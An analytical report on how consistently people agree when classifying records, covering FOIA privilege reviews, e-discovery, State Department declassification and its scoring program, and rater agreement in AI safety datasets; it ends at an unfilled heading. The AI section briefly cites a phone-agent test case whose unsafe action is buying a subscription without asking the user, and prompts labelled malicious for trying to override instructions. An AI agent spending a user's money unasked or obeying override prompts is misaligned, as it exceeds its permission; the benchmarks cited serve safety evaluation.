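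When the reviewers compared notes, they found that many of the disputed paragraphs came from talking points or question-and-answer sheets prepared for an official who was about to announce a policy. The law on these documents was unsettled. In 2018, the federal district court in Washington reasoned in one ruling that an employee who drafts talking points needs to know that the advice will stay privileged, whether or not the speaker follows the script. In another ruling that year, the same court rejected such a broad reading because it would put many important public statements beyond the reach of the Act. An attorney who followed the first ruling would withhold paragraphs that an attorney who followed the second would release, without either of them misreading the text.

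Baron and colleagues conclude that agreement would have been higher if the attorneys had treated talking points consistently, but they don't report how many of the 75 disputed paragraphs involved talking points. The attorneys eventually agreed on every paragraph, with A giving way on 60 and B on 15. This produced a single set of labels for training a program, but a judge might have chosen different ones.

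The kappa of 0.67 may also slightly overstate the attorneys' agreement. The 447 paragraphs seem to include about 100 email headers, signature blocks and similar fragments that hardly anyone would withhold under this privilege. That estimate comes from the later experiments, in which withheld paragraphs made up 50.8% of the batch with the fragments and 65.7% without them. If both attorneys released all of the fragments, removing them would lower kappa to about 0.57. However, Reviewer A had already left out documents obviously outside the privilege, such as newspaper articles, and including those would have added easy agreement.

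### Training a program on one reviewer and testing it on another

If reviewers apply different standards, a program trained on one reviewer's labels should do worse when tested against another's. Baron and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of withheld paragraphs that the program found) and precision (the share of flagged paragraphs that the reviewer had withheld). The table gives the best program's F1 score in each test, out of 100. "Shared batch" means the 447 paragraphs that both attorneys labelled. The Rice papers came from Cynthia Rice, another of Clinton's domestic policy advisers.

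| Trained on | Tested on | Best F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's labels, shared batch | B's labels, same batch | 82 | 68 |
| A's labels, other Kagan papers | B's labels, shared batch | 78 | 68 |
| A's labels, all Kagan papers | A's labels, same papers | 70 | 49 |
| B's labels, shared batch | A's labels, other Kagan papers | 53 | 48 |
| A's labels, Rice papers | A's labels, all Kagan papers | 54 | 49 |

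Where a program trained and was tested on the same papers, the researchers held back part of them for testing. When tested against B's labels, a program trained on A's labels scored four points lower than one trained on B's, which is within the margin of error. When the test used A's labels, the score fell from 70 to 53 if B's labels were used for training, but it also fell to 54 when A supplied all the labels and only the papers changed. Both low scores came from programs trained on fewer than 500 paragraphs, about different subjects from those in the test. The paper lists differences between reviewers among the obstacles for such programs, but these results don't separate their effect from that of differences in the papers.

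A cleaner test would train one program on A's labels for the shared batch and another on B's, then compare them on the same new papers. The study's closest test replaced B's labels with the ones the attorneys had agreed on, which raised the score by less than a point. The agreed labels differed from B's on only 15 paragraphs, so a large change was unlikely.

Newer work on the Clinton papers has not added a second human reviewer. In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) used sentence labels from another research team to test a small language model that an agency could run on its own computers. The best version found 80% of the deliberative sentences, and 54% of the sentences it flagged were deliberative. The kappa between the model and the labels was therefore about 0.46, which doesn't measure how often two people would agree. Larooij and Graus call the task "inherently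 subjective". The batch that A and B had shared was the hardest for earlier text classifiers, which found at most 60% of its deliberative sentences. No other batch was reviewed by two people, so it is unclear whether this one was also unusually hard for people.

The wording of the question can also change how much text is judged exempt. In *Using ChatGPT for the FOIA Exemption 5 Deliberative Process Privilege* (2023), Baron, Rollings and Oard tested ChatGPT-3.5 on 1,719 of the Clinton paragraphs. When they asked only whether the privilege applied, the model labeled 27% of the paragraphs definitely or possibly exempt. This rose to 51% when they also supplied details from the top of the document and asked for an explanation with case law. That gap is wider than the one between the two attorneys on their shared batch, even though both figures came from the same model.

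### Lawyers sorting documents for lawsuits

There is much more evidence from legal discovery, in which lawyers search an organisation's documents for those relevant to a lawsuit or investigation. *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence* (Roegiest and McNulty, 2019) cites a survey by Oard and Webber in which average Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.31 to 0.59, though particular pairs of reviewers could fall outside that range. One study averaged only 0.18. *Accuracy, Agreement, Speed, and Perceived Difficulty of Users’ Relevance Judgments for E-Discovery* (Wang, 2011) reports that two professional teams in that study agreed with each other on 70% of 5,000 documents and with the original reviewers on 76% and 72%. Across the surveyed studies, agreement varied more between topics than between reviewers, so a kappa from a single batch of papers may be a poor guide to how well the same people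 would agree on another subject.

The largest panel in this group, described in Barnett and Godjevac's *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?* (2011), had seven teams. A company wanted to choose between five document-review firms, so it had them all sort the same emails and attachments and compared their answers with a law firm's. When that comparison was inconclusive, it turned to the answers of a second law firm that had reviewed the same documents. All seven teams had about three hours of training on the subject and the same written instructions. Of the 12,130 emails analysed, each counted together with its attachments, the most selective team marked 23% as relevant and the least selective marked 54%. The company never picked a winner because it trusted neither law firm's answers enough to use them as the standard.

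All seven teams agreed on only 43% of the emails, but unanimity is a strict test because one dissenting team is enough to prevent it. Barnett and Godjevac, who worked for a company that sold review software, use the 43% figure to argue that human review is less consistent than lawyers assume. The paper's counts show that pairs of teams agreed on 75% of the emails on average, which gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47. That is close to the 0.44 for four British assessors, although pairs of those assessors probably agreed on 83% to 90% of records.

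People can agree more when they share a definition. Roegiest and McNulty had nine lawyers at one company look for five kinds of clause in 50 contracts, and average kappas ranged from 0.67 to 0.77. The clauses had precise legal meanings and the lawyers already knew the company's definitions, so the researchers considered the result optimistic. They also counted any overlap between two highlighted passages as agreement, even if one lawyer had marked a sentence and the other a whole page.

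### How close these tasks are to security classification

| Study | Reviewers' question | Did they have to judge damage? | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald and colleagues | Would the government withhold this to protect international relations or personal information? | To some extent | 0.55 (two judges), 0.44 (four) |
| Baron and colleagues | Is this paragraph advice or opinion from before a decision? | No | 0.67 |
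| Barnett and Godjevac | Is this email relevant to the lawsuit? | No | 0.47 |
| Roegiest and McNulty | Where does this contract contain a clause of a given kind? | No | 0.67 to 0.77 |

The British study is the closest to classification. Foreign relations is one of the eight categories in Obama's executive order, and a reviewer who applies section 27 has to consider whether release would damage them. Evidence that someone shared information in confidence matters a great deal to that decision, as it presumably did to the diplomats who restricted reports of private meetings. But the study left out the exemptions for national security, defence and the security services, which are even closer to classification. Its assessors also decided whether to withhold a record without having to decide how much protection it needed. And because they were reviewing past records, some of the feared consequences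 might already have happened or become impossible, whereas an official who classifies a new cable can't know how events will turn out.

The Clinton study resembles security classification less than its use of government records suggests, because it left out the most similar step, judging whether disclosure would do harm. Since 2016, American law has required agencies to release even privileged advice unless they reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. Baron and colleagues told their reviewers to ignore this test because it depends on knowledge from outside the document. Including it could lower agreement, since two attorneys who both recognise a paragraph as advice may disagree about whether releasing it would do harm. It could also raise agreement if B decided that old talking points were now harmless and joined A in releasing them.

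The highest kappas in the table come from questions about what a text contains, and the lowest comes from the British study, the only one in which reviewers had to consider damage. Officials who classify new documents might therefore agree less often than the two attorneys did. But sensitive records were also rarest in the British study, which would lower its kappas even if its reviewers were just as consistent.

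## Second opinions on records already classified

Officials often judge a record that a colleague has already judged. Supervisors check reviewers' work, inspectors audit it, and appeals panels reconsider refusals to release. These second opinions cover many more records than the British and Clinton White House studies. But they are weaker evidence of agreement, because the second official usually knows the first answer and often judges years later. The largest set comes from the State Department, where a computer program has done the first review of most old cables since 2023.

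### How the State Department's program learned to release cables

Until 2023, a State Department reviewer opened each classified cable nearing the 25-year deadline and either declassified or exempted it. Eric Stein, then a senior official in charge of the department's records, said at the Office of Government Information Services' *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023) that reviewers typically released 98% to 99% of these cables.

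The department's data scientists trained a program on reviewers' 2020 and 2021 decisions about Confidential and Secret cables from 1995 and 1996. They assumed that those decisions were perfect, which Stein acknowledged was a risk. The program scores each cable from 0 to 1. A score below 0.10 means release, a score above 0.90 means exemption, and people decide everything in between. The program for the 1970s cables was instead built to predict the label the drafter had chosen.

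The data scientists tested the new program on about 78,000 cables from 1997. Reviewers had judged these in 2022, before the program existed, and the program had no access to their decisions. Jeffery Charlston, who runs the reviewing office, gave the results in Perspectives on History (2023). Reviewers had released 99.29% of the cables that the program confidently marked for release and exempted 81.43% of those it confidently marked to stay classified.

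Charlston doesn't report how many 1997 cables the program exempted, so kappa can't be calculated. If the program exempted the same share as in its first pass over the 1998 cables, kappa would be about 0.74. The department's chief data scientist told the Office of Government Information Services meeting that overall agreement was around 96%, but a program that released every cable would have scored 98% or 99%.

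### Two checks on the cables from 1998

In 2023 the department ran the program on all 121,536 of its classified cables from 1998, after retraining it on a sample that people had reviewed by hand. The program released 72,891 cables, exempted 1,427 and left 47,218 undecided. Reviewers checked a random sample of the releases and all of the exemptions. The data scientists retrained the program on the results and ran it again, and reviewers carried out another check. Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*, a poster from the department's analytics centre, reported these figures:

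| | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Cables the program released / exempted / left undecided | 60% / 1% / 39% | 91% / 1% / 8% |
| Releases checked | 1,587 | 2,037 |
| Officials agreed with the release | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Exemptions checked | 1,427 | 405 |
| Officials agreed with the exemption | 86.9% | 58.1% |

The poster has no kappa, but its percentages and Charlston's counts are enough to calculate one for the first check, leaving out the undecided cables. The calculation assumes that the 1,587 releases in the sample were typical of all 72,891. The estimated decisions are:

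| | Officials release | Officials exempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program releases | 72,818 | 73 | 72,891 |
| Program exempts | 187 | 1,240 | 1,427 |
| Total | 73,005 | 1,313 | 74,318 |

Po = (72,818 + 1,240) / 74,318 ≈ 0.9965

Pe = (72,891/74,318 × 73,005/74,318) + (1,427/74,318 × 1,313/74,318) ≈ 0.9638

κ = (0.9965 − 0.9638) / (1 − 0.9638) ≈ 0.90

This is much higher than any kappa from the studies in which people reviewed government records independently. But it depends on very few cables, since 99.9% agreement on 1,587 releases means officials objected to only one or two. If they objected to two, the true objection rate could plausibly be as high as 0.45%, and kappa would then be about 0.82.

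For the second check, the only guide to how many cables the program released and exempted is the poster's rounded shares. Taking 91% and 1% at face value, and again assuming that the checked cables were typical:

Po = (91 × 0.995 + 1 × 0.581) / 92 ≈ 0.9905

Pe ≈ 0.9781

κ = (0.9905 − 0.9781) / (1 − 0.9781) ≈ 0.57

This figure is uncertain because the 1% could stand for anything between 0.5% and 1.5%, which would put kappa between 0.46 and 0.61. Also, 1% of the cables is about 1,215, three times the 405 exemptions that officials checked. If the program exempted only those 405, kappa would be about 0.39.

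### Why agreement fell

Stehle and colleagues attribute the 58.1% to reviewers misinterpreting the guidance, and report that the problem went away after the department reinforced its policy. Apparently the reviewers had wanted to release about 170 cables that the department thought should stay classified. If so, a single misunderstanding led trained officials to disagree with the program on two in every five exemptions. But the poster doesn't report the agreement rate after the correction, or how many of the 170 decisions the reviewers changed.

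If the misreading affected only the exemptions, it also can't account for the whole drop in kappa. Officials objected to only about ten of the 2,037 releases they checked, but the program released so many cables that such objections make up slightly more than half of the estimated disagreement. If officials had again upheld 86.9% of the exemptions, kappa would have been about 0.74, still well below 0.90.

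The cables in the second check may have been harder to judge. After retraining, the program decided most of the cables it had previously left to people, and some of its new exemptions were probably borderline.

### Did the reviewers see the program's answers?

No published account settles whether the reviewers saw the model's predictions, but they probably did. Charlston writes that they were "confirming those results", much as they would check one another's work. A timeline in the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) includes the entry "Model predictions loaded to ADR". ADR is the software module that lines up cables for reviewers, so the predictions went into the system the reviewers used. None of the department's descriptions mentions hiding them.

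The kappa of 0.90 may therefore be partly due to reviewers deferring to the program. The lower estimate of 0.74 for the 1997 cables, where the reviewers had decided first, is consistent with that. But retraining on cables from 1998 could also explain the difference, and the 1997 estimate depends on a guess about the number of exemptions. The reviewers were clearly willing to overrule the program in at least the second check.

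Both kappas also leave out the cables on which the program was unsure, which numbered 47,218 in the first round, almost two fifths of the total. Charlston looked at similar cables from 1997 and found ambiguous material on which human experts might also disagree, along with cables containing other agencies' secrets. Including the cables on which the program was unsure would probably lower both kappas.

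The checks show that reviewers in 2023 applied roughly the same standard as colleagues had a few years earlier, at least on the easier cables. But they don't measure how often two reviewers would agree on a cable left undecided.

The program was still in use at the last public report. The department had run 450,000 cables through it by June 2024, and the State Department's *Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2025) describes its use during 2024 on cables from 1999. The department was also exploring whether it could use the program on other kinds of records. In the minutes of the Office of the Historian's *Advisory Committee on Historical Diplomatic Documentation* (2024), an official says about 3% of cables were exempted or referred to another agency. The department doesn't appear to have published an update on the program in 2026, or agreement figures for cables from any year after 1998.

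### Hillary Clinton's emails

Hillary Clinton used a private email server as Secretary of State and later handed over 54,000 pages of messages. Officials reviewed them before release and decided that some contained classified information. Clinton and her aides were arguably just as expert as the reviewers, as Souza and colleagues point out, but much of the public debate assumed that the reviewers were right and she was wrong. If the two groups were equally expert, the review was an accidental test of whether officials agree, and the first such test whose results the government had published in 75 years of official secrecy.

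The review of Clinton's emails was a badly incomplete test of agreement, because the collection held only messages sent outside the secure system and Clinton's side had therefore used a single label throughout. Souza and colleagues found that the reviewers had classified 6.9% of the emails her side had treated as unclassified, which makes percent agreement 0.931. Chance agreement is also 0.931 (1 × 0.931 + 0 × 0.069), so kappa is 0. It would have been 0 whether the reviewers had classified 1% of the emails or 60%.

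Properly measuring the error rate of Clinton and her aides would require the messages they sent over secure systems, including any that didn't need protecting. Judging whether they were unusually careless would also require the error rate for the rest of the State Department.

The 6.9% also mixes different kinds of decision. James Comey, then FBI director, said in July 2016 that the responsible agencies judged 110 of about 30,000 emails to have contained classified information when they were sent or received. Agencies had classified about 2,000 others as Confidential only afterwards. An official who sent one of those 2,000 emails and the reviewer who later classified it may have been answering different questions.

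Agencies also disagreed with one another. In July 2015, the inspectors general of the State Department and the intelligence agencies announced that four emails in a sample of 40 had contained classified intelligence from the start. State Department officials disputed that the material had been classified at the time. The sample was too small and too focused on intelligence to show how often the agencies would disagree across the whole collection.

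### What audits find

Auditors normally draw their samples from records that officials have already classified, so they can find records that should have been open but not sensitive records that officials wrongly left open. As with the Clinton emails, every record has the same label on one side of the comparison, so an audit can yield an error rate but not a meaningful kappa for whether records should be classified.

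For its *Evaluation of Department of State Implementation of Executive Order 13526* (2013), the State Department Office of Inspector General examined 34 classified documents from 2011 and judged one to be overclassified. Twenty came from the department's archive of telegrams and emails, twelve from its intelligence bureau and two from safes that held Top Secret papers. The inspectors chose roughly equal numbers of several types of document, so the 3% rate isn't an estimate for the whole department. Even in a random sample, one case in 34 would be compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 15%.

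The overclassified document was a telegram that mentioned an earlier Confidential message without revealing anything in it. Its author had copied the old marking onto the new telegram and accepted that this was wrong once she learned the rules, so the error didn't come from a difference of opinion about danger. All 34 documents also had faulty markings, such as a missing name or unmarked paragraphs, but these don't show that anyone misjudged the contents.

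In 2006, the Information Security Oversight Office did a much larger audit, of 1,353 records that agencies had withdrawn from public access at the National Archives. It concluded that 64% clearly met the standard for classification, 24% clearly did not, and 12% were questionable. Because the public had previously been able to read these records, they were more likely than most to be contested. The gap between 3% and 24% therefore doesn't show that officials at the State Department were more careful than those at other agencies.

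Both audits also depended on the auditors' judgement, and nobody tested it by giving the same records to a second team. The oversight office's audit guidance has a category for records whose classification is arguable. Auditors who judged these records differently would report different error rates.

### What appeals find

Requesters decide which refusals to appeal, and they have good reason to pick the weakest ones. Suppose that agencies refuse to release 1,000 documents and that an appeals panel would agree with 950 of those refusals. If requesters appeal only 100, including all 50 that the panel thinks are wrong, the panel will overturn half of the refusals it reviews, even though it would agree with 95% of all refusals. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel has ordered the release of further text in most of the documents it has ruled on, and this kind of selection could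 explain much of that.

Time also passes between the two decisions. *Dubious Secrets* (Richelson, Burr and Blanton, 2003) describes a 1992 request by the National Security Archive, a private research group, for CIA estimates about China. The CIA refused in 1998 to release any part of them. After an appeal, it released nine in 2002, four in full and five in part. The editors treat this as evidence that reviewers' judgements are subjective. They may be right, since the estimates were already decades old in 1998. But another four years had passed, and the second reviewer knew that someone had challenged the first decision.

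Officials can also treat similar records differently because the rules have changed. Powers (2026), in *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver*, told other agencies that they could release certain State Department information dated 2006 or earlier without asking the department first. The waiver covers more than earlier ones did, and ISOO (2026), the government's classification oversight office, expects it to speed up declassification. An official who referred a 2005 record to the department in May 2026 and another who released a similar record in July might agree completely about how sensitive the records were. The waiver will also reduce the number of records on which two agencies give separate opinions.

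### Two versions of the same page

When agencies release the same document twice with different passages blacked out, readers can see where the reviewers differed. Richelson and colleagues write that there are hundreds of such cases. In one, a December 1974 CIA report on terrorism included a joke about a plot against the "annual courier flight" of the Government of the North Pole. A CIA reviewer released the joke in 1997, and another withheld it in 1999, although it is unlikely to have become more dangerous in between.

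In June 1994, David Van Tassell of the National Security Council staff twice reviewed a 1987 email about a discussion of Iran and Iraq. The second time, he blacked out almost entirely different words. Only three lines were missing from both versions, so anyone with both could read nearly the whole message. When the National Security Archive pointed this out, Van Tassell released all of it.

Here the text, the official and the month were the same, so differences in values or training between people can't explain the result. If officials are often this inconsistent with themselves, some of the disagreement between them would remain even if they all shared the same standards. But the editors were looking for questionable decisions, so their examples can't show how common the problem is. An agency could find out by quietly returning some documents to reviewers who had already judged them.

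## How far raters agree on harmful AI outputs

Blind second opinions are much easier to find for AI outputs than for secret cables, because raters don't need a security clearance and researchers who build safety datasets often have two or more people label the same items independently. In studies from 2025 and 2026, chance-corrected agreement ranges from below 0.2 to almost 0.9. Much of that spread seems to come from which items the researchers picked and what they asked about them.

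### How an item gets its label

*Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for assistants that can see images and describes the labelling in unusual detail. In one example, a user asks where the elevator is and attaches a photograph of flames and smoke.

The team took requests and answers from public safety datasets and added some written by experts or language models. Raters use fifteen core rules to choose one of four actions. "Allow" means ordinary help, "warn" means help with a warning or restriction, "review" means the assistant should check something first, and "refuse" means no help. The elevator question presumably calls for "warn", since someone in a burning building should avoid the elevator but still needs a way out.

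Two raters from a pool of five label each item separately. If they disagree, for example because one chooses "warn" and the other "refuse", a lead adjudicator and a language model each propose a label. Three raters who weren't involved then vote on the proposals without knowing who made them, and the winning proposal becomes the final label. The item also goes to a vote if the two raters agree but a separate model gives a different label.

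The two raters chose the same action for 85.5% of 27,819 items, a kappa of 0.755. They disagreed on about 4,030 items, each of which received a single final label.

Disagreement among raters can disappear from the published record. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) tested language models for harms to disabled people. Four raters with experience of disability judged 525 responses, with two raters per response, and the pairs disagreed on 143. A fifth rater labelled 57 of those harmful and 86 safe. The original raters had agreed that about 67 responses were harmful, so the fifth rater decided nearly half of the 124 final "harmful" labels. The team is withholding the annotations to protect the raters' privacy, so outsiders can't see which responses the raters disagreed on.

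Some datasets have only one rating for most prompts. For *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), two Arabic-speaking safety experts independently judged a random 500 of 10,754 Arabic prompts. They disagreed about whether a prompt was harmful in 5.6% of cases. The team considered their agreement good enough to give each of the remaining 10,254 prompts to only one of them. At the same rate of disagreement, a second expert would have disputed about 570 of those.

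Merging labels hides disagreement too. For the same project, two experts labelled 1,440 chatbot responses. They disagreed on 315 when their judgements were sorted into three classes, but on only 204 when the same judgements were merged into "safe" and "unsafe", a drop of more than a third.

In *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), raters could flag prompts that were too ambiguous to label or that they preferred to skip. The team dropped 222 of 1,946 annotations, mostly because of these flags, and some of the dropped prompts would probably have divided the raters.

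Some projects use language models for much of the labelling. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had two people label 1,050 prompt-response pairs and compared those labels with ones from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They judged the agreement close enough to use the model's labels for all 41,944 pairs.

A second reviewer may also see the first reviewer's answer, as reviewers at the State Department probably did. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that operate a phone. The reviewers who verified the test cases could see the initial labels, although two experts later judged a sample of the agents' actions independently.

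Some researchers collect many more judgements per item. For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) gathered 47,408 ratings of 2,904 responses, about sixteen per response. Google's DICES dataset keeps every rater's answers, so researchers can study who disagrees with whom.

### The published figures

All the figures in the table compare people with other people, before any adjudication.

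| Study | Raters | Items | Labels | Percent agreement | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelnasser and colleagues | 2 experts | 500 prompts | 12 final labels | 91.0% | κ 0.89 |
| Abdelnasser and colleagues | 2 experts | 500 prompts | Harmful or not | 94.4% | κ 0.82 |
| Van Doren and Ford | 17 trained raters | 2,904 responses | Five-point scale | – | α 0.80 |
| Tang and colleagues | 2 experts | 158 agent actions | 3 | 86.1% | κ 0.78 |
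| He and colleagues | 2 from a pool of 5 | 27,819 requests and answers | 4 | 85.5% | κ 0.76 |
| Abdelnasser and colleagues | 2 experts | 1,440 responses | Safe or unsafe | 85.8% | κ 0.71 |
| Mishra and colleagues | 2 people | 1,050 responses | Harmful or not | 92.6% | κ 0.66 |
| Kim and colleagues | 4 with experience of disability | 175 prompts | Five-point scale | – | α 0.63 |
| Ferrao and colleagues | 6 students | 225 borderline prompts | 2, merged from 4 | – | κ 0.55 |
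| Kim and colleagues | 2 from the same 4 | 525 responses | Harmful or safe | 72.8% | mean κ 0.31 |

The order would change if the table ranked studies by percent agreement. Mishra and colleagues' raters matched on 92.6% of responses, more often than the experts who judged phone agents, but their kappa is lower because harmful responses were rare. One rater marked 161 of the 1,050 responses as harmful and the other marked 103. Those totals and the percent agreement are enough to recover the full table of counts:

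| | Second rater: harmful | Second rater: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: harmful | 93 | 68 | 161 |
| First rater: safe | 10 | 879 | 889 |
| Total | 103 | 947 | 1,050 |

In 68 of the 78 disagreements, only the first rater called the response harmful. Disagreements between the two attorneys who reviewed the Clinton papers were similarly one-sided, and in both studies one person apparently had a lower threshold than the other. The kappas are also almost the same, but partly by coincidence, because the attorneys agreed less often and used their two labels much more evenly.

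The 1,050 responses also seem to include a larger share of harmful ones than the full collection. Gemini marked 15.5% of them as harmful, compared with 3.7% of all 41,944. If the two people had rated a set with so few harmful responses in the same way, their kappa would have been about 0.60.

### Clear and borderline prompts

Abdelnasser and colleagues took most of their prompts from existing collections of harmful requests, and many were easy to judge. Both experts called 390 of the 500 prompts harmful and 82 harmless, and they disagreed on the other 28.

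Ferrao and colleagues looked for hard cases for their dataset, AIMS. They trained three text classifiers on part of WildGuardMix and kept only prompts whose average predicted chance of being harmful was between 35% and 65%. WildGuardMix had marked seven in ten of these as adversarial, which usually means the writer had disguised the request, for instance as fiction. Six university students then labelled the prompts on a four-point scale: completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful and completely harmful. After the team merged the scale into two labels, kappa was 0.55 on the 225 prompts that had more than one rater.

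The researchers play down the disagreement because most of it was between neighbouring points on the scale. But two of those neighbouring points, "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful", fall on opposite sides when the scale is merged into two labels. If the students used the two final labels about equally often, a kappa of 0.55 means that more than a fifth of paired judgements conflicted on whether the prompt was harmful.

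Borderline prompts are the obvious explanation for the gap between 0.82 and 0.55, but the raters also differed. Safety experts rated the Arabic prompts, while students, who had practised on 30 shared examples, rated the AIMS prompts.

In a single study, Tang and colleagues found that two experts agreed almost as often on borderline actions as on representative ones. The experts agreed on 86.1% of 158 representative actions (κ 0.781) and 85.0% of 40 borderline ones (κ 0.748). Because the study had only 40 borderline actions, the true rate of agreement on them could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 93%.

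The phone task may also have been easier to judge because the researchers had specified a safe and an unsafe action for each case. In one case, a user asks an agent to download a song, and a page appears requiring a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe one is to tap the subscription button. Any other response counts as doing nothing useful. Experts with such a reference answer have less reason to disagree than students trying to infer what the writer of a disguised prompt wants.

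### Prompts and responses

People seem to agree less about responses than about prompts, although neither of the two studies that measured both makes a clean comparison. Abdelnasser and colleagues' experts agreed on 94.4% of prompts, while experts who judged responses agreed on 85.8%. But the team chose the responses so that at least one of three text classifiers had flagged about half of them. A random sample of chatbot answers would probably have included more that were plainly harmless.

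In Kim and colleagues' study, alpha was 0.63 for prompts and mean kappa was 0.31 for responses. Raters scored prompts from 1 to 5 but labeled each response either harmful or safe. Alpha can count near misses on an ordered scale as partial agreement, so the gap between the two figures overstates or understates the difference in agreement by an unknown amount.

Agreement on responses, however, was low even by Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive than kappa to a lopsided mix of labels. The raters matched on 382 of 525 responses, and AC1 is only about 0.55 on those counts. The kappas behind the average ranged from 0.10 to 0.72, apparently for different pairs of raters. With six possible pairs, each pair would have shared fewer than 90 responses, so the highest and lowest kappas are uncertain.

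Agreement varied a lot by type of harm. Kappa was 0.09 for responses to prompts about pity and glorification, and 0.18 for those about erasure (ignoring a disability when it is relevant). Agreement was highest on physical harm and stereotyping. It is much easier to dispute whether an admiring remark about a disabled person is patronising than whether it is harmful to tell a blind person to touch a hot pan to see if an egg is done.

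The raters' scores for the prompts suggest that they had different thresholds. One rater's median score was 2 and another's was 4, yet they put the categories of harm in almost the same order. If they applied those thresholds to the responses, two raters could agree that one response was worse than another and still disagree about which to label "harmful". Each rater also gave the highest scores to categories close to their own experience of disability.

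Prompt labels are a poor substitute for response labels. Mishra and colleagues compared two raters' judgements of responses with the prompts' existing labels. One rater's judgements matched the labels on 61% of pairs (kappa 0.24) and the other's on 57% (kappa 0.17). Most of the mismatches were malicious prompts that had received safe answers. Some prompts were labelled "malicious" because they tried to override the model's instructions, whether or not they asked for anything dangerous.

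### Confirming a label, choosing one and using a scale

The highest kappa in the table, 0.89, is for the final labels on the Arabic prompts, which combine harmfulness with one of eleven categories such as privacy or violent crime. The experts agreed on these labels slightly less often than on harmfulness alone (91.0% of prompts compared with 94.4%), but kappa is higher because it adjusts for chance agreement. They would have matched by chance on about 20% of prompts with the twelve possible final labels, and on about 69% with the two harmfulness labels, one of which covered most of the prompts.

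Each prompt came with a proposed category, which both experts saw and either accepted or rejected. They made the same decision on 94.2% of the 291 prompts that both considered harmful and that had a specific category to check, for a kappa of 0.84. If a category was rejected, the prompt went into "Other", so the experts couldn't propose alternatives. They might have agreed less without a proposed category, but the team didn't test this.

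Adding options usually gives raters more room to disagree. When the same experts judged the 1,440 responses, kappa was 0.71 with two labels and 0.60 with three. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger gap for three pairs of raters. Kappa was between 0.74 and 0.82 when they decided whether a model had refused a request, and between 0.16 and 0.50 when they used a five-point scale. Recognising a refusal is also simpler, so the length of the scale can't explain the whole difference.

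Results from He and colleagues show that raters can agree well when choosing among four options if each has a clear meaning. Raters reached 91.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.82 even on the choice between "warn" and "review", where people might be expected to hesitate. The rule for that choice is fairly concrete: raters choose "warn" when the danger is known and "review" when a missing fact determines whether help is allowed. A five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful" leaves much more to the rater's judgment.

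### The model that wrote the response

Van Doren and Ford of Appen, which supplies AI developers with labelled data, tested four models on adversarial prompts with and without images. Twenty-six people wrote the 726 prompts, which were meant to provoke harmful answers. Seventeen raters scored the answers from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful" without knowing which model had written them. Alpha was 0.80 overall but ranged from 0.53 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.82 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

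The overall alpha is higher than the individual alphas for three of the four models. Pooling the models combines answers from one that was mostly harmless with answers from another that was often dangerous, which makes the answers easier for raters to tell apart. Alpha for a whole test set therefore depends partly on how much the tested models differ.

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, repeated the test on four newer models with twelve raters, each of whom scored all 2,904 new answers. They also reported Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered labels:

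| Model | Ratings of "not at all harmful" | α | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Qwen Omni | 66% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 61% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Pixtral 12B | 38% | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Pixtral Large | 45% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 89% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 0.28 | 0.93 |

Raters agreed least on GPT-5's answers as measured by alpha, but least on Pixtral 12B's as measured by AC2. Raters put 87% of their scores for GPT-5 on the two lowest points of the scale, so they were rarely far apart, and AC2 is high. Alpha is low because the answers varied so little that raters had little chance to show they could tell a worse answer from a better one. Scores for Pixtral 12B covered the whole scale. Raters could broadly separate its dangerous answers from its harmless ones, but often differed by several points on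 how dangerous an answer was.

Both statistics are correct, but either one alone would mislead a reader. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of models as raters, reports raw agreement alongside alpha and kappa for much the same reason.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both received the lowest rating 81% of the time, yet their alphas are 0.94 and 0.36, so the rarity of harm can't fully explain the low alphas. When raters found harm in GPT-4o's answers, they often scored it as serious, whereas most of the harm they found in Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers was mild and therefore easier to dispute.

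Refusals may also affect agreement. Van Doren and Ford attributed the low alpha for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to its frequent "default refusals", in which a model declines to engage. But in the follow-up, 63% of ratings of GPT-4o were default refusals, compared with only 13% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. A better explanation might be that Claude's refusals were harder to recognise. More than half of the disagreements over its answers were about whether an answer was a default refusal or a harmless reply, and so weren't about harm.

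This could have affected alpha only if the researchers treated refusals as a separate point on the scale. The follow-up contains some evidence that they did. When 89% of ratings are the same, two raters who score at random in those proportions match about 80% of the time, but the follow-up reports exact agreement of only 64% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Agreement that low is possible if refusals had their own point on the scale. Scoring refusals separately might also explain why alpha for this model fell from 0.53 in the first paper to 0.28 in the follow-up, on what appear to be the same 47,408 ratings. Ford and colleagues don't explain the change.

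### Labels for training and labels for tests

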